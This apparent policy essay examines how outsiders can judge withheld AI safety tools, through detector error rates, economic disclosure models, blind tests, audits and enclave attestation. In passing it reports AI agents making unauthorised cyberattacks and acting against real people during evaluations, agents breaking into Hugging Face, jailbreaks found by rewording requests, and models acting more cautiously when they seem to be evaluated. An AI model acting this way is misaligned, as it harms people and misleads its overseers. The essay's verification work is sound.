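A detector can also do harm when nobody tries to evade it. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays with a detector that has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, roughly what OpenAI reported for textGrain on short psychology passages.

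| Essays written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 20 | 16 | About 10 | 38% |

As with OpenAI's 2023 detector, false flags make up a much larger share of all flags when few students cheat. At a 1% false positive rate, an honest student who submits 20 essays has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of being falsely flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Srinivasan (2024) judged that even a 1% rate is unlikely to be good enough for education.

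Under the European Commission's code, the public should generally be able to use a detector if they may see the content it checks. The code makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text because the detection results may mislead people. Developers may restrict those detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, but only until more reliable methods become standard.

However, gated access doesn't change the error rate. Experts get the same 9 or 10 false flags as anyone else, and the benefit is that they know not to treat a flag as proof. The code's list of expert users includes educational organisations, so the school in the example might well qualify. The school, which can punish the student, would then have access to the tool, while a suspicious classmate would not. Gating could also prevent the student from repeating the test.

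A stricter threshold would protect honest writers more directly. On 200-token passages, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the detection rate from 80% to about 50%, assuming that scores for marked and unmarked text have a similar spread. If 20 essays were AI-written, the school would correctly flag about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 1 other essay. Detection is more accurate on longer texts. Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want less than one false positive in a million. A detector could meet that standard and still catch 80% of unedited texts at about 650 tokens, or roughly 500 words, according to the square-root rule for watermark scores. Because real essays vary, the necessary length would be greater, but many essays would be long enough.

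A public detector could therefore refuse short passages and flag only very strong signals. Its users would probably also want to know how strong the signal was, but the probability that would help a careful teacher interpret a result also makes a detector much easier to exploit. A developer could give the public only a yes-or-no answer and reserve the exact probability for approved users. This risk of exploitation is a better reason to restrict access than the false positive rate alone.

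OpenAI's worry about people who write in English as a second language is partly about detectors that judge writing style, which Dathathri and colleagues note may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. A watermark detector looks only for the key's pattern, so writers who use no AI should face the same false positive rate whatever their first language.

OpenAI expressed concern for people who do use AI for help. Even a correct flag can be unfair to them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts a statement itself, has Claude tidy or translate it, and ends up with an AI mark on the document. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has a model translate it is in the same position.

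Suppose 200 of 1,000 students write in a second language and half of them use AI in this way, compared with a tenth of the other 800. With the same detector, the school would flag about 81 of the 200 (41%) and about 71 of the 800 (9%). Almost all the flags would correctly identify AI use. But anyone who took each flag as evidence of cheating would treat the first group far more harshly, even if the school allowed translation.

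This is a good reason to interpret a flag carefully, but a weak reason to withhold the detector. The school can decide which kinds of help it allows and ask students for their drafts before accusing anyone. If it can't check for a watermark, it may turn to a commercial detector that relies on writing style, which could put second-language writers who used no AI at greater risk of being wrongly accused.

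## When a claim about a withheld tool deserves belief

A teacher who can't run a detector has only the developer's description of it. The developer knows far more about the tool and benefits if it sounds good. Economists have studied the same problem with claims made by job applicants, doctors and used-car dealers. Their models suggest judging such a claim by how much less likely someone with a worse product would be to make it.

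### Cheap talk

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) uses "cheap talk" to mean communication that is costless, nonbinding and unverifiable. A developer's statement that its unreleased detector is "highly accurate" comes close to this, because it takes a few seconds to write, it commits the developer to nothing, and outsiders can't test it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much talk of this kind can convey. A sender knows a fact, and a receiver acts on what the sender says. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the fact lies in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the receiver can learn. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist.

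Suppose a tool's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The public wants to estimate it exactly, and the developer wants the public to overestimate it by 10 points. The developer can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30", but nothing more precise. The public will estimate the midpoint of the stated range, which is 15 or 65. A developer whose tool scores exactly 30 would like the public to believe 40, which is 25 points from both estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. Developers with better tools prefer to say "above 30" and those with worse tools prefer to say "below 30", so both tell the truth. If the developer wanted an overestimate of only 5 points, it could credibly distinguish three ranges, but if it wanted 25 points or more, the public would learn nothing from its claims.

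Most companies that announce a safety tool want the public to think as well of it as possible, whatever its quality. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, lists this among the cases where cheap talk is always uninformative, because the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. If the public trusted the words "highly accurate", makers of poor tools would use them too.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that talk can be credible, though it does not generally work. When OpenAI warned in 2023 that its detector was very unreliable on short passages, the warning was cheap talk, but teachers had good reason to believe it. OpenAI stood to gain little from false accusations based on its tool, so on this point it shared the interests of honest students and careful teachers.

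### Signals that cost something

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. In his example, an able worker produces 2 and a less able worker produces 1. Reaching education level *y* takes the less able worker *y* in money, time and effort, but takes the able worker only *y*/2.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. The less able worker won't study if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. The able worker will study if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though education in this example makes no one more productive.

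The separation comes entirely from the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. So an announcement isn't convincing just because it was expensive, since a polished launch video costs the maker of a poor detector as much as the maker of a good one.

An invitation to outside testers can be evidence that a withheld tool works, even before the results arrive, if the testers are free to publish a failure. Suppose public trust is worth 10 to any developer, hosting the testers takes staff time worth 2, and a public failure does 20 in damage. If a good tool fails the test 10% of the time and a poor one fails 90% of the time, the expected loss from inviting testers is 4 for the good tool's developer and 20 for the poor tool's. Only the good tool's developer gains more in trust than it expects to lose,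 so only that developer benefits from the invitation. If developers can suppress bad results, the loss is 2 for either tool, and both developers will invite testers.

A developer's reputation can also give some reason to believe its claim. Spence chose job applicants as his example partly because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Large AI developers announce tools several times a year, so they have more to lose from a false claim than an applicant with an inflated CV. But a false claim damages a developer's reputation only if somebody discovers it, which is harder when nobody outside the company can use the tool.

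### Why silence should give bad news away

In the models so far, the sender can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another line of research, which assumes that people can withhold information but can't lie. That assumption leads to a much more hopeful conclusion.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples later and would catch a false number. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Hiding apples gains the seller nothing, so the seller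 discloses the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist selling to first-time customers.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to show a buyer. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds a fact only if it is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling, because the seller with the best news discloses first, then the seller with the next best, until only the seller with the worst news has any reason to stay silent.

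Developers often don't publish the error rates of their AI safety tools. Anthropic has marked Claude's text worldwide since August 2026 and explained the watermark twice, without giving a detection rate or a false positive rate. If unravelling worked for these tools, developers would publish their error rates without any law requiring it. Even a developer with a mediocre false positive rate would not benefit from hiding it, because readers would assume an even worse one.

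### Why the argument fails for withheld tools

Unravelling requires that the audience can check what the developer says, that it knows the developer has the information, and that disclosure has no downside. Withheld tools tend to meet none of these conditions.

Grossman's result covers only statements that a third party can verify afterwards at negligible cost. The weight of a diamond qualifies. A doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" doesn't, because nobody has specified what "best" means. "Highly accurate" is vague in the same way. The 99.9% figure for OpenAI's older watermark is more specific, but even a precise claim is weak evidence when outsiders can't run the tool and count its mistakes.

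Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's later earnings. In his model, investors can't be sure that a silent manager knows anything, so managers with bad news can hide among those with no news.

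Suppose tools' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one developer in four hasn't tested its tool. If every tested developer with a score below 33 stays silent, half of the silent group is untested and half is tested. The untested tools average 50 and the tested ones about 17, so readers should value a silent developer's tool at the group's average of about 33. A developer that scored 25 therefore does better by staying silent, while one that scored 40 does better by publishing its score. In this example, a third of the developers that have results can hide them, even from perfectly rational readers.

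Disclosure can also be costly. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises Robert Verrecchia's 1983 finding that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news must be before a firm will release it. Suppose the spread of scores is the same, every developer has tested its tool, and disclosure takes the equivalent of 10 points off a developer's score. A developer with a score of 20 then gets 10 by disclosing. If everyone below 20 stays silent, silence is also worth 10, so 20 is the dividing line. If the deduction is 20 points, the dividing line rises to 40, and at 50 points or more no developer has a reason to disclose.

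Disclosing information about a safety tool could help attackers or rivals, but how much it helps varies greatly with the kind of information. The list of warning signs behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier could help someone build a weapon, so readers can't infer anything about the classifier's quality from Anthropic's silence about the list. A text detector's false positive rate would do little to help someone evade the detector. The developer has also almost certainly estimated that rate, because it needs an estimate to choose a sensible threshold. Neither Verrecchia's excuse nor Dye's fits very well, so silence about this rate deserves more suspicion than silence about how a classifier works.

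Verrecchia found that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. A developer known to have tested a detector on a million texts should therefore look worse for withholding the results than one that tested it on fifty.

True figures can mislead too if the developer picks the best of them. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer therefore assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. Suppose a developer tests a detector on ten subjects and publishes detection rates of 95%, 92% and 90% for three of them. Readers who know there were ten tests should assume that the other seven rates were 90% or lower, but others may think the developer ran only three.

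### How people read silence in the laboratory

Even when all three conditions hold, people still have to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether they do. In a simple laboratory game, a sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on what they had or hadn't seen. The researchers also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and receivers what they believed about the withheld information.

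Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were too trusting about what they hadn't been shown.

A hypothetical game shows how receivers reward silence when they guess too high. Suppose each sender has a number from 1 to 5 and wants receivers to guess high, and receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender says nothing. Only senders with a 1 or 2 will stay silent. The undisclosed numbers then average 1.5, so the receivers' guess is one point too high. If they learned this and lowered their guess to 1.5, senders with a 2 would start to disclose, and soon only those with a 1 would stay silent.

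Jin and colleagues found this excess trust in participants who did not get repeated feedback. The public usually doesn't get repeated feedback on withheld tools either. A school that sees no false positive rate in an announcement rarely learns the rate later, so it has little chance to discover that an omitted rate is often a bad one. Regulators and specialist journalists have more practice than participants in a short experiment and may be harder to fool.

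### How far an announcement should move belief

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's tool works, meaning that it meets some agreed standard. Suppose also that developers with working tools announce them 80% of the time, and developers with tools that don't work announce them 40% of the time. Out of 200 developers, 100 have working tools and 80 of those announce them, while 40 of the other 100 announce theirs. Of the 120 announced tools, 80 work, so an announcement should raise the reader's belief to 67%.

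Now suppose outsiders put all 120 announced tools through a test that good tools pass 90% of the time and poor ones 10% of the time. Then 72 of the 80 good tools pass, and so do 4 of the 40 poor ones. So 72 of the 76 tools that pass, or about 95%, are good.

| What the reader learns | Belief that the tool works |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The developer announced a tool | 67% |
| It announced a tool, which passed the outside test | 95% |
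| It announced a tool, which failed the outside test | 18% |
| The developer announced nothing | 25% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. For each piece of evidence, the reader multiplies the odds that the tool is good by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the tool is good divided by the chance if it is poor. The announcement has a ratio of 80/40, or 2, and passing the test has a ratio of 90/10, or 9. A reader who starts at even odds therefore ends at 2 × 9, or 18 to 1.

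People who start from different beliefs can reasonably disagree after the same announcement. A reader who gave the tool a 10% chance beforehand should move only to 18% after the announcement, and to 67% after the test. This reader would need more evidence to be convinced, but still has no reason to ignore the test.

The test's ratio of 9 also depends on readers hearing about every result. If the developer commissions five independent tests and reveals only that its tool passed one, a poor tool has a 41% chance of producing at least one pass. The ratio then falls from 9 to about 2.4, and the announcement and the reported pass together raise belief to only 83%.

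### What makes an announcement informative

An announcement about a withheld tool is stronger evidence that the tool works when the developer of a poor tool would be less likely to make it. A high detection rate alone is weak evidence, because a program that flags everything detects every case. If the developer also reports a low false positive rate, and is telling the truth, the tool can't be such a program.

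Lying is riskier for a developer that publishes its test conditions, such as the length and subject of the texts, the amount of editing and the number of texts tested, because anyone who later gains access to the tool can repeat the test and expose a false figure. Readers can also use the number of texts to judge how much luck could have helped. A detector that catches 19 of 20 texts has a measured rate of 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. If it catches 950 of 1,000, the true rate is probably within about 1.5 points of 95%.

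An admitted failure makes a developer's claims more credible if admitting it hurts the developer. Anthropic reported that self-assessment, its method of having Claude rate its own conversations, still let most attacks through when used to block them. A company inventing results would have little reason to invent that one. But a developer explaining why it won't release a tool benefits from describing the tool's weaknesses, so those admissions deserve less credit.

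A penalty deters false claims only in proportion to the chance of discovery. If a false claim is worth 10 to a developer and outsiders have a 50% chance of exposing it, a penalty above 20 makes lying unprofitable. If withholding the tool cuts that chance to 5%, the penalty has to exceed 200. Secrecy therefore weakens the deterrent, whether the penalty is legal or a loss of customers.

Grossman also suggests that when buyers can't check quality, a seller can guarantee an outcome they can see. A carmaker may be unable to prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Similarly, a lawyer can charge $10,000 after a win but only $1,000 after a loss.

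A detector's developer could promise $100 to every honest writer the detector wrongly flags. Over 100,000 honest texts, the promise would cost $100,000 at a false positive rate of 1% and $1 million at a rate of 10%, so a developer with a poor detector would be reluctant to make it. But Grossman's result assumes that buyers can't influence the event that triggers payment, and some people who had used AI would falsely claim to be honest writers. A bug bounty on a safeguard, like the one Anthropic ran for its Constitutional Classifiers, mostly avoids this problem because participants have to demonstrate the failure.

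A promise also needs a date or some other clear point after which anyone can see if the developer has broken it. Anthropic promised a detection service for Claude's text "soon" without setting a date, so critics could call the company slow but couldn't show that it had broken its promise.

### Two announcements from OpenAI

OpenAI's August 2024 statement about its text watermark and its October 2026 announcement of textGrain are useful to compare because the company's general reputation applies to both.

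| | Text watermark, 2024 | textGrain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | None | A target of 1% |
| Test conditions | Types of editing, without figures | Subject, length and share of words replaced |
| Admitted failures | Yes, in defence of not releasing the tool | Yes, with figures, for a tool going into use |
| How outsiders could expose a false claim | No practical way | Approved users can count errors, and others can rebuild the method |
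| A promise that could visibly fail | None | To start marking eligible EU text within weeks |

Readers had good reason to believe the 2024 statement that the watermark existed, because Aaronson had described the project publicly and the Wall Street Journal had seen internal documents about it. They had much less reason to believe that it was "highly accurate." If makers of poor tools would use that phrase 90% as often as makers of good tools, it should raise a reader's belief that the tool is good from 50% to only 53%. The weaknesses OpenAI listed supported its case for withholding the tool, but readers don't have to rely on its honesty there, because independent researchers have also found that rewording removes watermarks.

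The textGrain figures deserve more belief. OpenAI published a detection rate of only 17% for moderately edited text, which a developer trying to make its detector look good would be unlikely to do. If makers of poor tools were a quarter as likely as makers of good ones to publish such detailed results, a reader who gave the tool a 50% chance of being good would raise that to 80% after the announcement. That confidence should extend only to the kinds and lengths of text that OpenAI tested.

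OpenAI's promise to watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU is weaker than it looks because OpenAI didn't say what makes text eligible. If an approved researcher collected a hundred long answers from ChatGPT in Paris and found no watermark in any of them, OpenAI could reply that none were eligible.

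## How outsiders can verify a tool they cannot have

Outsiders can check a tool without getting a copy of it. They can send the developer examples to run, work inside the company under a contract, or rely on secure hardware that runs the tool without showing it to anyone. The methods differ in which of an announcement's four claims they can confirm.

| Method | What the outsider sees | Tool exists | Performs as stated | In use | Reduces harm |
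|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test | A verdict on each item | Yes | Yes, for similar items | Only if a mark turns up in fresh output | No |
| Government test or audit | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Yes | Yes, if the testers run the tool | Only with access to live systems | Rarely |
| Published hash | A short fingerprint of a file | No | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A verdict, with proof that a fixed program produced it | Yes | Only together with a blind test | For answers that carry a proof | No |
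| Attestation | A signed record of which program ran | Yes | Yes, for the test that ran | For answers that carry a record | No |

### Blind tests

In a blind test, outsiders submit items whose true labels only they know, and the developer returns the tool's verdicts. To test a watermark detector, they could mix essays that students wrote by hand in an exam room with answers they generated with the model that adds the watermark. Once every verdict is back, they count the mistakes.

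Suppose the detector flags none of *n* innocent items. If its true false positive rate is *f*, the probability of this result is (1 − *f*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any rate that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an *f* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So testers who see no false alarms can claim a false positive rate below 1% after 300 innocent items, and below 0.1% after 3,000.

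Each false alarm raises the highest rate that the testers can't rule out:

| False alarms | In 300 innocent items | In 3,000 innocent items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

Even a good detector will often make at least one mistake in a test. One that wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent items would clear all 300 in a sample only 22% of the time. In a sample of 3,000 it would make about 15 mistakes, a result that would still support a claim that its true error rate on innocent items is below 0.8%. Testers who want to treat the developer fairly therefore need a large sample and should expect some errors.

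OpenAI sets textGrain's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. If the tool meets that target exactly, a test on 3,000 innocent texts should produce about 30 false alarms. That result would show only that the rate is below 1.4%, which rules out 2% but doesn't precisely confirm 1%.

These figures apply only if the testers drew their items independently from the kind of text they care about. If a detector judges style, testers may learn little more from 300 paragraphs by ten students than from one paragraph by each. A clean result on news articles doesn't show that the detector works on school essays.

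A developer can also score well with a poor detector. OpenAI could search its own records for the submitted passages instead of looking for the watermark, or have staff read the doubtful ones. Testers can rule out human readers by demanding thousands of verdicts within minutes, but to rule out a search of the records they need some proof of which program ran.

Blind tests seldom show whether a tool is in use, but watermarks are an exception. If someone with approved access to a detector finds OpenAI's watermark in text that ChatGPT wrote that morning, OpenAI is watermarking at least some of ChatGPT's output.

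Safeguards are harder to test this way. If a classifier blocks all 300 harmful requests picked at random from a list, it probably misses fewer than 1% of requests like those. But an attacker can keep rewording one request until it gets through, as participants did in Anthropic's public challenge to its Constitutional Classifiers. Testing a safeguard properly therefore takes skilled people who are free to adapt their requests as they go.

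### Government testers

Governments employ some of those people. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute also tests developers' safeguards and helps to improve them.

According to the UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers found some way around the safeguards of every system. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That would put off a casual user, though probably not a determined group.

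This is better evidence than a developer's own report, because the institute doesn't sell the models. It also shows that safeguards can improve a lot without becoming secure. A customer still can't apply the average trend to a particular product, since the government found that protection varied between companies.

Government testers don't always test the safeguard. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, September 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's model before its public release. The testers turned off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had.

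The institute published a technical report, so outsiders can study how it reached its result. But it tested the model without its classifiers. To measure the classifiers' effect, the testers would have to repeat the same simulations with them on and compare the two attack rates. For example, if the model attacked in 20% of runs without classifiers and completed an attack in 2% with them, the classifiers would have stopped 90% of the attacks.

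Developers can also withdraw their cooperation. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute called its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) later described reports that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute published its GPT-6 Astra report three days after Kelly's article, so access had not stopped for every model. Still, because its access is voluntary, the institute can't promise the public that it will check the next safeguard.

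Testing can be dangerous too. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains why the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. During an evaluation, AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people, which the institute reported in August. It resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring.

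PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This gives outsiders a reason to want the centre's methods and data along with its verdict, particularly when the White House has a stake in a company's success or failure. The report doesn't show that anyone changed a result.

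### Auditors inside the company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of private auditors who would check developers' safety claims using confidential information. They describe four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs. For a withheld safeguard, the levels would work roughly as follows:

| Level | Length | What auditors could do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
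| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Switch classifiers on and off, and rely on the company's word for much of the rest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff, and check that the tested model is the one customers get | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Examine any system and monitor changes continuously | Several million dollars a year |
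| AAL-4 | Continuous | Look for deliberate deception, using hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results and descriptions of the safeguards, though reading a description of a safeguard is a much weaker check than attacking the safeguard itself. In another analysis, METR read an unredacted safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. This helps when a developer cites security as its reason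 for secrecy, because an outsider can confirm the reason without revealing the secret.

An audit can mislead even when its findings are accurate. While Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors, an auditor who tested only the public service could have truthfully reported that the classifiers worked. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". They also warn about "configuration drift", where a developer passes an audit and later loosens a threshold or swaps in a different classifier. They want certificates to lapse automatically after important changes and auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

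The proposal asks for much more than developers now provide. Most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary customers have, and those who get more usually work under confidential contracts that the developer negotiates case by case. Several of the paper's writers work for evaluation organisations, which would gain business if developers adopted the proposal, so the cost estimates need close examination. The gaps they describe are still real.

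### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another four years. A critical report that loses the client would cost the auditor $2 million, even if the fee under the contract doesn't depend on the findings. Auditors who work for free can face similar pressure, because they need the developer's cooperation to see the next model.

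Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when financial auditors depend on a few large clients. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay for AI audits instead of the companies being audited. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The researchers don't recommend one model, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They do recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for the most favourable auditor, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in a company they audit.

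The issue has become urgent because six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor called for rules covering the profession, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The auditor has an interest in such rules, but the point is sound, because the cheapest audit will tend to win if customers can't tell a good one from a bad one.

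Personal ties are harder to regulate than fees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported criticism of METR, which had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One of the lead investigators is married to someone who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that it takes no money from the leading developers and that the appointment came after the investigation ended. AI companies point out that the field is small and that their former employees are well qualified to test models. Banning everyone with such ties would leave very few auditors, so disclosing the ties may be the best practical option.

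In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have similar access to the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports objections from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo said auditors who share an office and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. He also thought that reserving a right to redact undermined the plan from the start. A third party, such as METR in its review of redactions, could limit the damage by deciding whether each cut is justified.

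Chiodo argued that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents can be useless unless someone tells the auditors which of a developer's many settings matter.

Even an independent auditor may get unrepresentative answers. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which researchers kept the task the same but varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The average effects were small, but auditors can avoid the problem by running some tests from ordinary customer accounts. This would also prevent the developer from singling out testers' accounts for stricter safeguards.

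### Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the original hash. A developer could publish a classifier's hash when it announces the tool. Auditors who later examined the classifier could recompute the hash to confirm that they had the same version.

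Outsiders cannot tell from the hash alone whether the file contains a good classifier, or any classifier at all. The hash also changes completely after a trivial update, so they can see that the developer changed something but not whether the change matters.

A hash alone does not hide a secret that has few possible values. For example, if a developer publishes the hash of a two-digit threshold between 0.01 and 0.99, anyone can hash all 99 values and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

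Testers can also publish a hash of their answer key before a blind test, so they can prove afterwards that they didn't change a label to embarrass the developer.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer could publish a hash of its detector, run the detector on a submitted essay, and return the verdict with a proof that it came from the hashed program. The outsider would know that the verdict didn't come from a search of old records, but would learn nothing about the detector's secret key.

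Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues note in *Attestable Audits* (2025) that zero-knowledge proofs for AI models are orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware. If an ordinary check takes a tenth of a second and the proof takes a thousand times as long, the user waits 100 seconds. That could be acceptable for one disputed essay, but not for a safeguard that must screen millions of conversations. A watermark detector may be a better candidate than a large classifier because its calculation is much simpler.

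### Attestable Audits

Secure hardware offers a faster approach. Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program the enclave loaded. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge used both to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test to the developer.

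1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that will score the answers.
2. An enclave starts from a publicly available program and creates an encryption key. The processor signs an attestation covering both.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
4. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and outputs a single overall result.
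5. The processor signs a record linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, a new enclave checks that its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a record showing that the tested model wrote it.

The researchers tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, on enclaves rented from Amazon. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in an enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), making the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The enclave generated 1.84 tokens per second and the GPU 202, so a test with 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

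Most of that penalty came from running the model on an ordinary processor. Some newer GPUs support enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version using them could cost only about five times as much as normal. Brundage and colleagues describe an early pilot in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried a similar system on Nvidia GPUs, but only with small models that were not in public use.

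The same arrangement would suit a withheld detector well. A developer could load its watermark detector and key into an enclave, and a group of schools could load 3,000 essays with known authors. The enclave would output only the two error rates. The schools would learn whether the false positive rate was close to 1%, and the developer could not search its records or have staff read the essays. Because the enclave would not reveal the result for any single essay, someone trying to evade the watermark would learn almost nothing. A detector like the one in the 2022 scheme needs only a key and simple arithmetic, so the slow processor would hardly matter.

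Users of an enclave have to trust the company that made it. Running the test on hardware from several makers gives more protection against a false result, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that current AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. That risk may be acceptable for a detector's error rates, but it would be more serious for the warning signs behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

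### Proof-of-Guardrail

Attestation can also help show that a safeguard is in use. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who claims to run a particular open-source safeguard, or guardrail, on a private AI agent.

The developer loads a public program into an enclave. The program contains the guardrail and handles everything going into and out of the agent. The hardware records a hash of the program, and the developer then adds the agent, which outsiders never see. When a user sends a request, the program runs the agent under the guardrail and returns the answer with an attestation that covers the program, the request and the answer. The user computes the hash of the public program and compares it with the one in the attestation, which wouldn't match if the developer had removed the guardrail.

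The researchers simulated three kinds of cheating: altering the guardrail's code, altering the attestation and altering the answer. The check caught all 210 attempts. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower. Producing an attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The enclave needed a larger rented computer, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50, which a business could easily afford for one agent.

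The paper warns that proving a guardrail ran does not prove that the answer is safe. In the researchers' tests, one of the guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its flags were wrong. A user could receive a harmful answer with a valid proof. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered only the program that called it, and users had to trust the service.

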